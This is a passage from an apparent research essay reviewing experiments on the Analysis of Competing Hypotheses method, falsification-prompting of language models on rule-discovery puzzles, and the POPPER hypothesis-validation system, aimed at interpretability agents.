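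Later versions of ACH replace the pluses and minuses with ratings from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), but add up only the negative ones. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows that a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 therefore loses to one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, because −2 is worse than −1 and the four strong matches are ignored. The rule resembles Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Popper had in mind universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan refutes. Few claims about one country's plans or one attention head's function are universal claims that a single observation can refute.

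Marking evidence as "consistent" also hides how strongly it favours a hypothesis. If evidence has a 90% chance of appearing under one hypothesis and a 50% chance under another, it is consistent with both, but it should nearly double the odds of the first relative to the second.

### Sixty clues about an explosion

Robert Folker of the US Air Force made the earliest comparison of ACH with less formal approaches. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he found significant advantages for ACH. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, call the result mixed because ACH helped analysts solve one problem but not the other.

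Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own trial, which they republished in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. They recruited 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them to explain a 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. There were three hypotheses: a crewman rammed the powder bags into the gun too hard, friction caused a spark, or the gun captain planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15 and divided 100 points among the hypotheses after each round. Twelve took an ACH tutorial and filled in a matrix as they read. The other twelve just read the evidence and rated it at the end.

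Investigators never settled the cause, so the trial couldn't measure accuracy. Instead, it measured confirmation bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in a hypothesis and how strongly they rated the next round's evidence as supporting it, with a higher correlation indicating more bias.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Former or current analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
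| No analysis experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

ACH greatly reduced bias in people without analysis experience. It had no significant effect on bias in analysts, who were less biased to begin with, and it didn't make either group more willing to abandon its first choice.

Even the benefit for beginners is doubtful, because it depends on twelve people and the significance test counted each person's nine correlations as separate observations. The two groups also rated the evidence at different times. People who rate everything at the end may adjust their ratings to fit a conclusion they have already reached, which would look like confirmation bias. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign of this among the experienced analysts, but they did not check the beginners, the group that showed the benefit.

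Participants mistook evidence against a hypothesis for evidence in its favour, or the reverse, in only 14 of 984 opportunities. They understood which way the evidence pointed but gave more weight to whatever favoured their current view. A critic that checks only whether an agent has read each result correctly would miss this kind of bias.

The UK's Cabinet Office teaches intelligence staff its own version of ACH. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that Whitesmith (2019) found no effect of ACH on confirmation bias or on the influence of the order in which evidence arrives. The test scenario drew on the intelligence about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Participants' trust in a report depended most on whether its source might be lying, but this version of ACH leaves credibility out of its scores.

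That null result is weak evidence by itself and doesn't rule out a modest improvement. The trial had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit (half a standard deviation, or a Cohen's d of 0.5).

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami tested ACH on working analysts, using a problem with a correct answer. Fifty analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience, were due to take a course that included ACH. A randomly chosen half took the ACH training before the experiment and used the method on the problem. The other half took the training afterwards and could approach the problem however they liked.

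Analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (Acanda 5%, Bango 20%, Conda 30%, Dengo 45%) and how common 12 characteristics were in each. For example, the man was under 40, as were 10% of the Acanda and 90% of the Conda. If the characteristics are assumed to be independent, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8% for Acanda, 15% for Bango, 46% for Conda and 31% for Dengo.

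| Measure | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error per tribe, in percentage points | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.68 | 0.17 |

ACH didn't make the analysts more accurate. The group without it did about 4 points better in the unrounded averages, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make assessments worse, but this difference doesn't support a claim that strong. The result is evidence against a large benefit, because the confidence interval runs from 2 points better with ACH to 11 points worse.

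The last row shows that ACH made analysts much better at recognising which items were useful (d = 1.59, a very large effect), because they compared each item with every tribe. This did not lead to better answers. In the group without ACH, people who judged the evidence well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but that relationship almost disappeared in the ACH group.

Part of the reason may be that ACH includes no instructions for using the population shares, or base rates. If the tribes were equally large, the 12 characteristics would make Acanda the most likely at 36%, with Conda at 33%. Conda is the most likely only because there are six times as many Conda as Acanda, so someone who weighed the characteristics perfectly but forgot the base rates would choose the wrong tribe.

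### How the trained analysts used the method

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. The denominators differ because some analysts without a set method wrote too little to code.

| What the analyst did | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
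| Took account of which evidence was diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Counted only evidence against each hypothesis | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Counted evidence on both sides | 19 of 25 | 16 of 20 |
| Scored the evidence consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Only a fifth of the trained analysts followed ACH's central rule. Most added up the evidence for and against each hypothesis, as the untrained analysts did. That is arguably the better strategy, because it uses all the information.

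The untrained analysts also didn't behave as Heuer's account predicts. Just four counted only the supporting evidence, and 16 drew a matrix unprompted. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is meant to reduce confirmation bias, so it can't achieve much with people who show little of it.

The scores of the ACH group also contained more noise. "Inconsistent" and "highly inconsistent" have no agreed definition, so two analysts can agree about the evidence and disagree about the totals. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which five items count mildly against hypothesis A (−5) and three count more strongly against B. An analyst who gives each of those three a −2 gets −6 for B and favours A. An analyst who gives each a −1 gets −3 and favours B. (The paper states these two outcomes the wrong way round, but the point survives.)

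### Uncertain evidence and repeated evidence

The tribes task supplied exact percentages, which analysts seldom have. For a more realistic test, Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, and gave them six cases of graffiti. In each case the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence came from a background check, which used the terms "likely" or "highly likely", and from two informants with official ratings such as "completely reliable" or "reliability cannot be judged". Some participants followed the ACH steps, and the rest used no set method.

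These cases had no true answer, so Karvetski and Mandel checked whether each person's judgments were consistent with one another. Before seeing any case, participants said what probability they took each wording to mean. The researchers could then calculate what each participant should conclude. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, trusts one informant 55% and trusts the other 95%. The background check and the less trusted informant both point to a street artist, so the probability of a street artist is 79%. The more trusted informant then says "gang member", and that probability falls to 16%.

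The two groups did equally well on most measures. Participants' probabilities favoured the same hypothesis as the calculation about 65% of the time, and both groups were far too cautious, giving probabilities close to 50%. Some cases came in mirror-image pairs, with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped. The ACH group's answers to these pairs differed by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for the other group. This difference was small and of borderline statistical significance.

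The result most relevant to the matrix is that ACH users gave weight to evidence that was worthless by their own estimates. If a participant thinks an informant is right half the time, the informant's report should count equally for both hypotheses, and the matrix lets the participant record this. ACH users still scored such reports in favour of whatever the informant said, with about a third of the weight they gave to evidence they considered certain.

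Repeated evidence is another problem. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem and found that ACH users treated two perfectly correlated items as independent, even more so when the overlap was made obvious. An agent could easily make the same mistake by patching one attention head on 20 nearly identical sentences and entering the results as 20 separate rows of evidence against a hypothesis.

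Researchers also tested ACH outside intelligence work, with 191 law students investigating a suspect. With or without ACH, the students mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and the two groups' final estimates of guilt didn't differ. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

Two experiments published in 2024 each tested an assumption behind ACH. In the first, 161 staff and students at a UK university saw the same evidence as text, as an ACH matrix, or as a matrix with the hypotheses down the side. Putting the hypotheses down the side made people less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone, but the ACH matrix had no such advantage over text. In the second, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets evaluated hypotheses without ACH training. Of these, 66% balanced evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on opposing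 evidence, as ACH prescribes. Almost all of those who balanced the evidence changed their answer when its credibility changed, but only a third of those who relied on opposing evidence did. The latter figure is rough because that group had only nine people.

David Mandel is an author of the 2018 paper, the 2019 paper and both 2020 papers. The 2018 and 2019 papers describe the same experiment, so the evidence is less varied than it seems from the number of papers. But Whitesmith, and Cheikes and colleagues, worked separately from Mandel and also found no benefit for analysts or no benefit at all.

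### Recalibrating and averaging

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that recalibrating the analysts' probabilities for the four tribes made them more accurate, without requiring anything more from the analysts. Exactly one tribe is correct, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%, but most people's added up to far more. Recalibration replaces them with the nearest set of numbers that adds up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so recalibration subtracts 5 points from each to give 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%.

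Recalibration cut the average error from 23 points to 15, a reduction of 35% (d = 0.96). It helped the ACH group about twice as much as the others (d = 1.37 against 0.69), because their totals were further from 100%. Afterward, the two groups were practically equal. Any harm ACH did on this task therefore came mostly from inflated totals, which a line of code can correct.

Averaging the recalibrated answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below the original. Averaging just three analysts' answers achieved most of the improvement. Mandel and colleagues also tried giving more weight to analysts whose numbers had been more coherent, but a plain average did slightly better.

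These are large improvements, but they start from a low base. The correct probabilities allow a comparison with answers that require no analysis:

| Answer | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 |
| Analysts' original answers | 23 |
| Recalibrated answers | 15 |
| 25% for every tribe | 13 |
| Base rates copied from the question | 10 |
| Average of all 50 recalibrated answers | 9 |

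Even after recalibration, the typical analyst did slightly worse than someone who ignored the evidence and gave 25% for all four answers. The average of 50 analysts was barely more accurate than copying the base rates. Mandel and colleagues noticed part of this. They found that averaging random numbers reduced error about as much as averaging analysts' answers did, because averages of random numbers settle near 25%. They also point out that answers with so little information make it harder to detect a difference between methods.

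The ranking of the tribes is better evidence that individual analysts had learned a little from the information they were given. As more of their answers were averaged, the order of the tribes moved steadily closer to the correct one, because averaging removed some of the noise. Averaging random numbers did not improve the order.

ACH may reduce the benefit of averaging people's answers. In the experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, participants gave probabilities before and after using the method. Their averaged answers were more accurate before they used it, and the gap was wider for larger groups. This is consistent with ACH pushing people towards the same errors, which averaging doesn't cancel.

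An interpretability system could pool its conclusions in the same way. Several independent runs would each give a probability for every hypothesis on a common list, and a script would rescale and average the probabilities. The runs would not need to see one another's reasoning. Runs of one model are likely to share errors, so the gain could be smaller than it was for 50 people.

### What defenders of ACH can reply

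Some objections to these trials are better than others, and the data answer only some of them.

Defenders of ACH can object that laboratory tasks are too short and tidy, since the method is meant for problems with more reports than anyone can remember, and the task about the tribes fits on a page. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This reply isn't fully convincing, because a shopping list can help with thirty items even if it doesn't help with three. The Iowa task is a better answer to the objection, because it had 60 items and conflicting experts, and the analysts who used ACH were still no less biased than the others. The graffiti cases answer the narrower objection that real evidence doesn't come with exact percentages. Nobody has tested ACH on a problem that takes weeks.

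Participants in the Iowa, tribes and graffiti experiments also received the full list of hypotheses, so none of these experiments tested Heuer's first step, in which people with different views think of explanations. If ACH's main benefit is getting the right hypothesis onto the list, these experiments couldn't have detected it. Dhami and colleagues describe one earlier comparison that did count the hypotheses people produced. Among its 27 junior engineers, those using ACH didn't consistently produce more than those using one of two other techniques. That sample is too small to show whether ACH helps people think of more hypotheses, so the step closest to the role of an alternative-hypothesis generator is almost untested.

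The training was brief: half a day in the tribes experiment, an emailed tutorial in the Iowa one, and a single slide plus instructions along the way for the graffiti cases. But brief training can work. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 analysts a simple way to lay out probabilities. Before the lesson, 53% of them always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable, and immediately afterwards 83% did. The improvement might not have lasted, and it doesn't show what a month of ACH training would do. The half-day course in the tribes experiment was also the one the organisation normally used, so the experiment is a fair test of ACH as that organisation taught it.

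If only five of 25 analysts followed the scoring rule, the experiment may have tested poor execution rather than ACH. We can use the tribes data to check what good execution would have achieved. Suppose an analyst scores a characteristic −2 if only 10% of a tribe would match the man on it, −1 if 25% would, and 0 otherwise. The 12 scores add up to −7 for each of the four tribes, Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo.

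The analyst might then delete employment and social status, which count against all four tribes. That leaves Conda and Dengo tied at −3, ahead of the other two at −5. Other cut-offs would give other totals, but an analyst who followed the rule faithfully wouldn't reliably have found the answer. Of the 25 ACH users, 20 ended up with tied hypotheses. A defender of ACH could fairly object that the task suits the method badly because its base rates are unequal and its characteristics are finely balanced.

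Intelligence agencies also depart from the rule. Dhami and colleagues note that under the UK Ministry of Defence's handbook, analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, then add up all the scores. This version is better in that it uses supporting evidence, but it adds scores, whereas Bayes' theorem requires multiplying probabilities. It would also need to be tested separately.

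Accuracy scores also don't measure some benefits that Heuer had in mind. A matrix leaves an audit trail, so a colleague who disagrees can point to the cell where the disagreement starts. The tribes data cast some doubt on this benefit, because nine of the 25 ACH users reached a conclusion that didn't match their own revised matrix, so the matrix didn't show the reasoning behind it. But a reviewer could see the mismatch, which would be harder in an essay. None of the trials tested whether a finished matrix helps a second analyst find mistakes, so they don't rule out this benefit.

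Groups might benefit from ACH more than individuals do. In an experiment that Dhami and colleagues review, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in every type of group but was weaker where the members had started with different beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether the method helped, and the difference between groups may come from sincere dissent.

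### A matrix for a language model

Language models may be better suited than people to the paperwork of ACH. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well they discover hypotheses, includes ACH among its structured analytical skills, with a matrix that rates evidence as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. A program can add up the scores the same way every time and reject a conclusion that contradicts them, which would remove two of the faults in the analysts' work.

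An agent could also use probabilities instead of minuses. Before running each planned experiment, it could write down how probable each possible result is under every hypothesis. If the probabilities are the same under every hypothesis, the experiment isn't worth running, and the agent can skip it. After the experiments, a script could multiply the probabilities of the observed results under each hypothesis, including supporting evidence and counting near-duplicate experiments once. The probabilities would still be the agent's guesses, and the calculation can't add a hypothesis that nobody listed.

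## Language models told to test against their own hypothesis

Researchers can also add a few lines to a single agent's prompt instructing it to look for evidence against its current hypothesis, which is much simpler than adding a second agent. Psychologists have tried such instructions on people for decades, and researchers have now tried some of the same ones on language models, using puzzles with known answers.

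### Wason's number puzzle

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to find it. They could propose other triples, and the experimenter told them whether each one fit the rule. Most people who try this puzzle first think of a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and propose triples like 6, 8, 10, which fit. But the true rule is "increasing numbers". Every triple that goes up by two also increases, so someone who tries only such triples will never find out that their guess is too narrow.

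Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize Wason's results in *Failing to Falsify*. Only six people were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it. A test is compatible if the triple fits the person's current guess and incompatible if it does not. The six who were right the first time ran 1.79 incompatible tests for every compatible one. The others ran 0.24, so about one in five of their tests was incompatible.

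Jhaveri and colleagues then gave puzzles of this kind to language models. The model alternates between stating a guess and proposing a triple, for up to 45 tests. A second model turns each guess into a short Python program that checks whether the next triple fits it. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests is

$$\text{I:C}=\frac{\sum_e I_e}{\sum_e C_e}$$

where $I_e$ and $C_e$ count the two kinds of test in episode $e$, up to the first correct guess. A low ratio is supposed to indicate confirmation bias.

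### A compatible test can refute a guess

That reading of the ratio has a well-known problem. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that which tests can refute a guess depends on how the guess overlaps with the true rule. Take the guess "numbers that go up by two":

| True rule | The guess is | What can refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
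| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | Only an incompatible test: 2, 4, 7 gets a yes |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | Only a compatible test: 1, 3, 5 gets a no |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | Either kind: 1, 3, 5 gets a no, and 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |

Wason designed his puzzle so that people's first guesses would be too narrow. In other problems, an investigator usually doesn't know whether a guess is too narrow. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguish testing the cases most likely to prove a hypothesis wrong, which is generally good advice, from testing cases that the hypothesis says won't have the property, which is good advice only when the guess is too narrow.

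They also worked out which kind of test is more likely to refute a guess of about the right breadth. Let $p$ be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and suppose the guess covers the same share. Then the cases it wrongly includes are as numerous as those it wrongly leaves out, but the first kind lie within a fraction $p$ of all cases and the second within the remaining $1-p$. For tests drawn at random,

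$$\frac{P(\text{refuted}\mid\text{compatible test})}{P(\text{refuted}\mid\text{incompatible test})}=\frac{1-p}{p}$$

If the rule fits one case in ten, a compatible test is nine times as likely to expose the error.

This matters for labelling SAE features because they activate on a small share of texts. SAGE's "won't" sentence, for example, was a compatible test that refuted the label "contractions ending in 'n't'". An agent that tested sentences without contractions to raise its ratio would probably have missed the error. However, the formula assumes random tests, and a carefully chosen near miss outside the label can be much more informative than a random sentence outside it.

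Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their target rules are generally broad, but some are not. One of their episodes starts from −1, −81, −91, and the hidden rule is that every number ends in 1. If a model guesses "descending" and tests 9, 6, 3, the test is compatible with its guess, and the answer "no" shows that the guess is wrong. That test would still count as a sign of bias in the ratio.

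### Two instructions that worked on people

Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions from research on humans. The first, Think-in-Opposites, is to pick one feature of the example, build a triple with the opposite feature, and see whether it still fits the rule. It comes from *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023). The second, Dual-Goal, is to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for triples called MED. DAX triples fit the original hidden rule and MED triples are all the others, so the feedback carries the same information as yes and no.

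There is good evidence from humans for the first instruction. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) split 180 people into three equal groups. One group was trained to think in opposites, and 78% of them solved the puzzle, compared with 37% of the untrained group. The third group listed the features of the example but not their opposites, and did no better than the untrained group (38%). The people trained in opposites proposed fewer triples before each announcement than the untrained group, but their triples were more varied, and more of them tried descending numbers early.

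Dual-Goal also helps people, but it doesn't make them test against their guess. Klayman and Ha point out that people given the DAX and MED version ran even fewer incompatible tests than usual. They treated the two rules as separate hypotheses and looked for triples that fitted each one. The instruction helped because it gave them a rival hypothesis, which they tried to confirm as they usually would.

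How much the rival helped depended on the example people saw. Branchini and colleagues describe experiments by Gale and Ball in which people were also shown an example of MED. About 75% solved the puzzle when the example was 6-4-2, which differs from 2-4-6 only in direction, compared with about 20% when it was 4-4-4. Explicitly telling people to look for triples that would get a "no" has had mixed results.

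### Eleven settings and two averages

Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models. Three ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers, for a total of eleven settings. They ran 80 episodes per setting under each prompt, using 16 hidden rules with five starting triples per rule. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the model stated the right rule.

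| Setting | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 21 | 36 | 40 |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning | 34 | 48 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| QwQ-32B | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 78 | 78 |
| **Average with reasoning** | **42** | **55** | **57** |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 23 | 29 | 13 |
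| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 33 | 36 | 10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21 | 38 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 16 | 14 |
| **Average without reasoning** | **19** | **25** | **13** |

The abstract reports that the instructions raised success "from 42% to 56% on average". Those figures match only the six settings with reasoning, where 56% is the average success rate under the two instructions. Across all eleven settings, success rose from 32% to 39%.

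Dual-Goal lowered success in three of the five settings without reasoning. The largest drop, from 33% to 10% for Qwen3-32B, mostly happened before the model had tested anything. Its first guess was right in 22.5% of episodes under the ordinary prompt but in only 10% under Dual-Goal, and with Dual-Goal it never found a rule after that. The instruction seems to have made the task more confusing for this model. Under the ordinary prompt, all of GPT-4o's successes were first guesses. None of its tests led it to a rule it hadn't already thought of, and advice about which tests to run can't help much if a model doesn't learn from the results.

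A high ratio is also not enough by itself. Within each group of settings, a higher ratio went with more success, but switching on reasoning in Qwen3-32B raised its success rate from 33% to 41% while cutting its ratio from 0.50 to 0.14.

The benefit looks real for the reasoning models, which ran the same number of tests under every prompt. The instructions did sometimes lead to more thinking, and Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as many tokens per turn with Dual-Goal. But Qwen3-14B wrote almost the same number with Dual-Goal as without it, and its success rate still rose from 34% to 58%.

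The scoring could favour the instructions, because an episode counts as a success if any of the model's guesses is right, even if the model later replaces that guess with a wrong one. A prompt that makes a model change its guess more often would score better without making its final answer more reliable, and an agent that explains a neural network has to commit to one answer.

### A missing idea or a missing test

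Jhaveri and colleagues also break the results down by type of rule and conclude that the benefits aren't concentrated in one type. That holds for Think-in-Opposites but not for Dual-Goal. These are averages over the six reasoning settings, in percent:

| Type of rule | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering, such as "descending" | 31 | 46 | 45 |
| Odd and even | 26 | 50 | 38 |
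| Sign, such as "all negative" | 14 | 26 | 72 |
| Number properties, such as "all prime" | 65 | 71 | 57 |

Only three of the 16 rules concern sign, but they account for about 70% of Dual-Goal's gain. This is likely because the models seldom considered sign until they had to describe the triples that the rule excludes. If so, Dual-Goal helped mostly by prompting the models to consider a hypothesis they had missed, as it does with people.

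Another experiment by Jhaveri and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave three Qwen3 models a list of 12 candidate rules, told them that each was equally likely, and allowed four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, from 0.87 to 1.91 and from 1.00 to 2.05. But their success rates barely changed (one stayed at 79% and the other rose from 77% to 79%), while the smallest model's rose from 69% to 78%. Jhaveri and colleagues think the easier task left less room for improvement, which is plausible. We would also expect smaller gains if much of the benefit comes from thinking of the right rule, since the list already supplies it. Most trials of ACH on analysts also supplied the list of hypotheses.

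After training on its own Think-in-Opposites answers, Qwen3-32B solved 64% of the puzzles under the ordinary prompt, which doesn't include the instruction, up from 41% before training.

In all of these cases, one model follows an instruction, with no second agent. A fair test of a separate devil's advocate should therefore also give such an instruction to the single agent it is compared with.

### Categories instead of numbers

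Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, criticize the number puzzles for not tracking how each guess relates to the true rule. They built a version that uses categories of things. The hidden rule might be "animals", but the three starting items (a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier) are all vertebrates. The natural first guess, "vertebrates", is too narrow, so only an incompatible test can refute it. For example, "ant, spider, crab" doesn't fit the guess but still gets a yes.

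Twelve models played 100 games each, with at most 20 turns per game. The best, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75% of games, and GPT-OSS-120B found it in 68%. The best model without reasoning found it in 41%. Small reasoning models did badly, and GPT-5-Nano found the rule in 12% of games. Models that used a larger share of compatible tests did worse (a rank correlation of −0.78). Compatible tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning.

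Bertolazzi and colleagues also had GPT-5 Mini classify how every guess related to the true rule. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, as the researchers had intended. They could then measure the share of tests that proved a guess wrong, which ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that more often chose compatible tests refuted far fewer of their guesses (a correlation of −0.94). This answers the objection about overlap for these games, because incompatible tests were the useful ones.

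But nobody told these models how to test, so the correlation doesn't show that an instruction would help. It may arise because stronger models both choose better tests and reason better about the results. Compatible testing was still associated with failure in a statistical model that accounted for differences between the language models, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Harder games could also produce the correlation, because a player who is stuck may fall back on compatible tests.

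Some failures came from bad hypotheses instead of bad tests. In lost games, the models more often guessed categories that only partly overlapped with the right one. They also guessed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one spelling guess in 92% of the games it lost. An agent that refutes such a guess makes little progress if its next guess is also about spelling.

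### More interventions, hardly more findings

*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested several research procedures in a simulated world much larger than a number puzzle. The world has five areas full of objects and instruments, and the agent gets 200 actions to explain why everything stops at the end of each cycle. An opening lesson teaches the theory that every object works independently at its own rate. This theory is exactly right at first, then starts to fail. In fact, several objects can belong to one hidden individual that acts through them in turn.

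The world contains 18 findings. The agent gets credit for one only if it has produced the evidence and written down what follows from it. Five models played with no added procedure and with each of three procedures:

- Self-critique rewrites a summary every ten actions, with the best current account, the open puzzles and the earlier beliefs that later evidence contradicted.
- Falsification keeps up to five rival accounts. Each comes with a next step and a predicted result. Before the agent acts, another call checks which accounts the step would tell apart and suggests a better step if it separates none. After the action, a further call marks every account whose prediction failed, and an account drops out after two failures.
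- Evolution keeps four candidate accounts, proposes variations on them and retains those that best fit the record so far.

The added calls didn't use up any of the 200 actions, and the agent still chose every action itself.

| Procedure | Extra findings, out of 18 | 95% interval | Added model calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 0.23 | −0.08 to 0.55 | about 10 |
| Falsification | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.56 | about 186 |
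| Evolution | 0.18 | −0.10 to 0.50 | about 215 |

Without falsification, the agents made no intervention in 18 of 39 episodes, much as Claude Code often skipped causal tests on circuits. Falsification reduced this to 5 of 39, but the extra interventions led to hardly any extra findings. The interval for the gain includes zero, and its upper end is little more than half a finding. Self-critique produced about the same gain with roughly one-eighteenth as many calls.

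Of these experiments, this one comes closest to pairing an agent with an alternative-hypothesis generator, so the small gain deserves some weight, but it doesn't settle whether the idea works. The rival accounts came from the same model as the agent's own, and the right account required a concept that nothing in the world mentions. If all five rivals lack that concept, the agent can keep refuting them indefinitely without finding the right account. Eleven models playing without a procedure rejected the opening lesson's theory in their notes in 46% of episodes on average, but none proposed the hidden individuals.

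Li and colleagues also tried supplying the concept in a one-page document that described the general form of the law. This added about one finding (0.8 to 1.2), four times as much as falsification did. Better agents made a larger difference. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, running in their developers' own coding tools, averaged 7.6 and 7.1 findings, against 3.5 for the eleven models on the same versions of the world. But even these two never stated the hidden individuals without the document.

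### How POPPER limits false positives

Li and colleagues adapted their falsification procedure from POPPER, a system that Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. The adapted procedure keeps POPPER's emphasis on refutation and its advance screening of tests, but drops the statistics that make it possible to state how often POPPER will accept a false claim.

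POPPER starts from a claim, such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a molecule that immune cells use to signal. One agent designs a test of something that should hold if the claim is true. Another model call rejects tests that aren't relevant to the claim. A second agent then runs the test on real data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.

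Running many tests and stopping at the first good result would produce false positives. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value $p_i$ into an e-value, and multiplying the e-values as it goes:

$$e_i=\kappa\,p_i^{\kappa-1},\qquad E=e_1e_2\cdots e_n,\qquad \text{accept the claim if } E\ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Here $\kappa$ is a constant between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate that the user will tolerate. We can think of $E$ as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the idea that there is no effect. If there is no effect, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most 10%, no matter when the gambler stops.

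For ZAP70, with $\kappa = 0.5$, the first test gave a p-value of 1 and cut $E$ to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised $E$ to 2.67. The third produced no result. The fourth gave 0.00047 and brought $E$ to 30.78, well past the threshold of 10, so POPPER accepted the claim. (The total works out if the failed test counted as a p-value of 1, which halves $E$ again.)

The guarantee needs three conditions. If the claim is false, every tested effect must be absent too. The agent must design each test without having seen the data it will use. And the decision to stop may depend only on results already in hand. A language model can easily break the first condition by proposing a test that would come out positive anyway, and this is what the relevance checker is for. Huang and colleagues ran POPPER with and without the checker, aiming for at most 10% false positives:

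| Claims | False claims accepted: with / without checker | True claims accepted: with / without checker |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings from six fields | 10% / 13% | 64% / 61% |
| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8% / 34% | 58% / 90% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 9% / 30% | 59% / 72% |

The checker is a critic that checks one narrow question, and the effect of adding it has been measured. If 40 of 100 claims were true, then at the interleukin-2 rates the system without the checker would accept 36 true claims and 20 false ones, so 64% of its accepted claims would be true. With the checker, it would accept 23 true claims and 5 false ones, which raises that share to 83%. The checker makes accepted claims much more reliable, but the system loses a considerable number of correct conclusions. The rates are rough because this data set has only 20 true claims and 50 false ones, but the result is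 still more encouraging than that of HeurekaBench's plan critic.

The mathematics can't protect against an agent that gets the p-values wrong. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, POPPER accepted 78% of the false claims about interleukin-2. Huang and colleagues found that misread p-values were the most common reason the system failed (36%), followed by weak test designs (28%).

POPPER's name is also slightly misleading, because the system tries to refute the opposite of the claim, that ZAP70 has nothing to do with interleukin-2, and never the claim itself. In the second test, the activity of ZAP70 rose and fell with that of related genes across tissues. That is evidence of a connection, but it fits equally well with the related genes controlling ZAP70, or with something else controlling them all. Huang and colleagues measured the error rate on false claims they made by shuffling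 columns of data, which destroys every relationship. The rate therefore measures how often POPPER finds a connection where none exists. It is little evidence of how often POPPER would accept the wrong explanation of a real connection, which is the main danger with circuits.

### From puzzles to neural networks

Labelling an SAE feature is quite like solving these puzzles, and testing a new sentence takes very little compute. An instruction that gets the model to try more varied sentences could well help, particularly if the model reasons before it answers.

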